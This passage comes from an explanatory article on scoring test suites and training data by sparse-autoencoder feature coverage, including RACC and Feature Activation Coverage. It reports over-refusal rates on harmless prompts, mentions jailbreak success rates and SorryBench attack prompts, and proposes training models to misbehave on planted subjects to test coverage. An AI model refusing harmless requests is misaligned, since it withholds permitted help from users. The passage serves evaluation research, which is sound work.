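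Other gaps may come from the method. Bohacek and colleagues measured activations on the text of the questions, so features for an assistant's behaviour in its reply could look neglected even if the questions prompt that behaviour. Faulty features can also make a concept look missing. If absorption stops a "starts with S" feature from activating on the word "short", a benchmark full of such words would seem to lack the concept. In an earlier version of their paper, Bohacek and colleagues acknowledged absorption, automatic labels and dictionaries that vary between training runs as limitations, and said they used the features to suggest hypotheses.

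The scores changed little across 100 trials that each dropped a random 20% of the questions, with standard deviations of 0.025 for coverage and 0.014 for performance. A dictionary from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, gave similar themes but not the same list of concepts. Similar themes are enough for finding ideas for new questions, but a percentage of covered features would depend on the dictionary.

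A feature can also get a low performance estimate because it happens to be active on difficult questions, even if the model has no trouble with the concept itself. Bohacek and colleagues call this the "hard-question confound" and haven't yet corrected for it.

### Do covered features predict anything?

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen team, compares feature coverage with benchmark results. The team estimated how many questions were redundant in each of 17 benchmarks. A benchmark counted as redundant if it activated few features for its size and a small random sample of its questions activated most of them. The team then ran 26 versions of a model on the benchmarks and measured how well small samples of questions reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of the versions.

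The two measures ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.85. Both tend to rise with the number of questions, so benchmark size could explain part of the correlation. The team pointed to exceptions, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was more redundant than a benchmark with twice as many questions. MATH, a harder set, activated 63% of the features that GSM8K activated, while GSM8K activated 10% of those that MATH did. The team concluded that a suite with MATH could drop GSM8K with little loss. That may be fine for ranking models, but a tester looking for failures could miss those that depend on the 37% of GSM8K's features that MATH did not activate.

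### Filling gaps in training data

Researchers have also used feature coverage to improve training data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, call their measure Feature Activation Coverage (FAC). They first collect a large reference set of texts for a task, such as detecting toxic messages. A language model reads the texts that activate each SAE feature most and decides whether the feature is relevant. The score is then

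FAC = (relevant features that the training data activates) / (relevant features that the reference set activates)

If the reference set activates 50 relevant features and the training data activates 40 of them, FAC is 80% and ten features are missing. For each missing feature, a language model writes candidate texts from the feature's description. The researchers pick one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, then give the model both as examples for writing more. They keep only new texts that activate the feature above a threshold, because a text can match the feature's description without activating the feature.

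Training on the new texts improved results on all four tasks tested. For toxicity detection, the score rose from 39.0 to 62.6, compared with 58.8 for the best rival method of generating data. Across training sets for this task, FAC correlated at 0.95 with the score after training. Measures of variety in words, grammar or text embeddings correlated only weakly with that score.

Li and colleagues also held the number of new texts at 200 and varied the share of missing features that those texts covered from 30% to 100%. The score rose at each step. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because dataset size, which often grows with coverage, can't explain the increase.

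The features can also come from a model other than the one being trained. For Qwen2 7B, features from Llama 3.1 8B gave results 1.6 to 5.1 points better than Qwen's own. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that different models share a space of features. The result could also mean that the main benefit is a good list of topics, which researchers might get without looking inside the model they want to improve. Li and colleagues caution that features from one layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, as early results on mathematics and programming suggested.

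*Qwen-Scope* describes a similar experiment on safety training. The team generated 4,000 examples to activate safety-related features missing from its data, which brought coverage of the target features to 99.74%. The model trained on these examples had a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 72% for a model trained on the same number of synthetic safety examples that didn't target missing features.

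That accuracy averages performance on harmful and harmless prompts. The model trained for coverage refused 20.5% of harmless prompts instead of 36%, but attacks succeeded 24% of the time instead of 20%. The whole improvement therefore came from answering more harmless prompts. The team says that feature coverage doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

### One test is not enough

These results concern training, where one example of a neglected concept can teach a model something. Tests are meant to reveal failures, and one test per concept can easily miss them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 5% of the prompts that involve some concept. The first such prompt covers the concept but has a 95% chance of missing the problem. Testers would need 59 independent prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, but the yes-or-no score would not change after the first.

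Coverage also doesn't measure whether the model answered well. Bohacek and colleagues make this point about their own method, which measures ability only through the benchmark's scores and uses activations to match those scores to concepts. RACC measures only the prompts, so a test suite would get the same score whether the model refused every request or complied with all of them.

A few tests can also produce a high score on pairs. The question about protecting users' data covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs by activating 24 components, and 11 such prompts could cover every pair if each activated a suitable set of 24. A concept missing from the calibration set, the reference set or the dictionary can't lower the score, because it isn't on the list. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect better dictionaries to reduce it. But one of the main reasons for testing is to find failures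 nobody has thought of, and these may involve concepts too rare for a dictionary to learn.

### How to check such a score

A useful coverage score should help testers find failures they would otherwise miss. Neuron coverage turned out to reflect a test suite's variety much better than its ability to reveal errors. The evidence that RACC reflects variety is also much stronger than the evidence that it reflects the ability to reveal errors.

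Wei and colleagues came closest to testing the search for errors in an experiment with a pool of SorryBench attack prompts, 70% of which had failed. They ranked batches of prompts by how much each would add to a score. The top half of the ranking contained about 110 successful attacks and covered 37 categories of harm with RACC, compared with 89 attacks and 33 categories with the neuron average. This is a real advantage, but they compared RACC only with neuron-level scores. A simple classifier for harmful prompts, or a rule that picks prompts from as many categories as possible, might do as well without measuring coverage.

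A stronger test would use failures that were unknown when the score was calculated. Before a model's release, researchers could score several suites of the same size and record which concepts each suite had neglected. If later failures involved the neglected concepts more often than equally common concepts that the suites had covered well, the score would have helped predict where the model fails. The concepts compared need to be equally common because users run into failures on common subjects more often.

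Researchers could get an answer faster by planting faults. They could train copies of a model to misbehave on particular rare subjects or combinations of subjects, without telling the people who choose the concept list and thresholds. They could then check whether test suites with higher concept coverage find more of the faults than suites of the same size chosen by topic, by text similarity or at random. Repeating the comparison with coverage measured over neurons, and then over random directions, would show whether the choice of directions matters.
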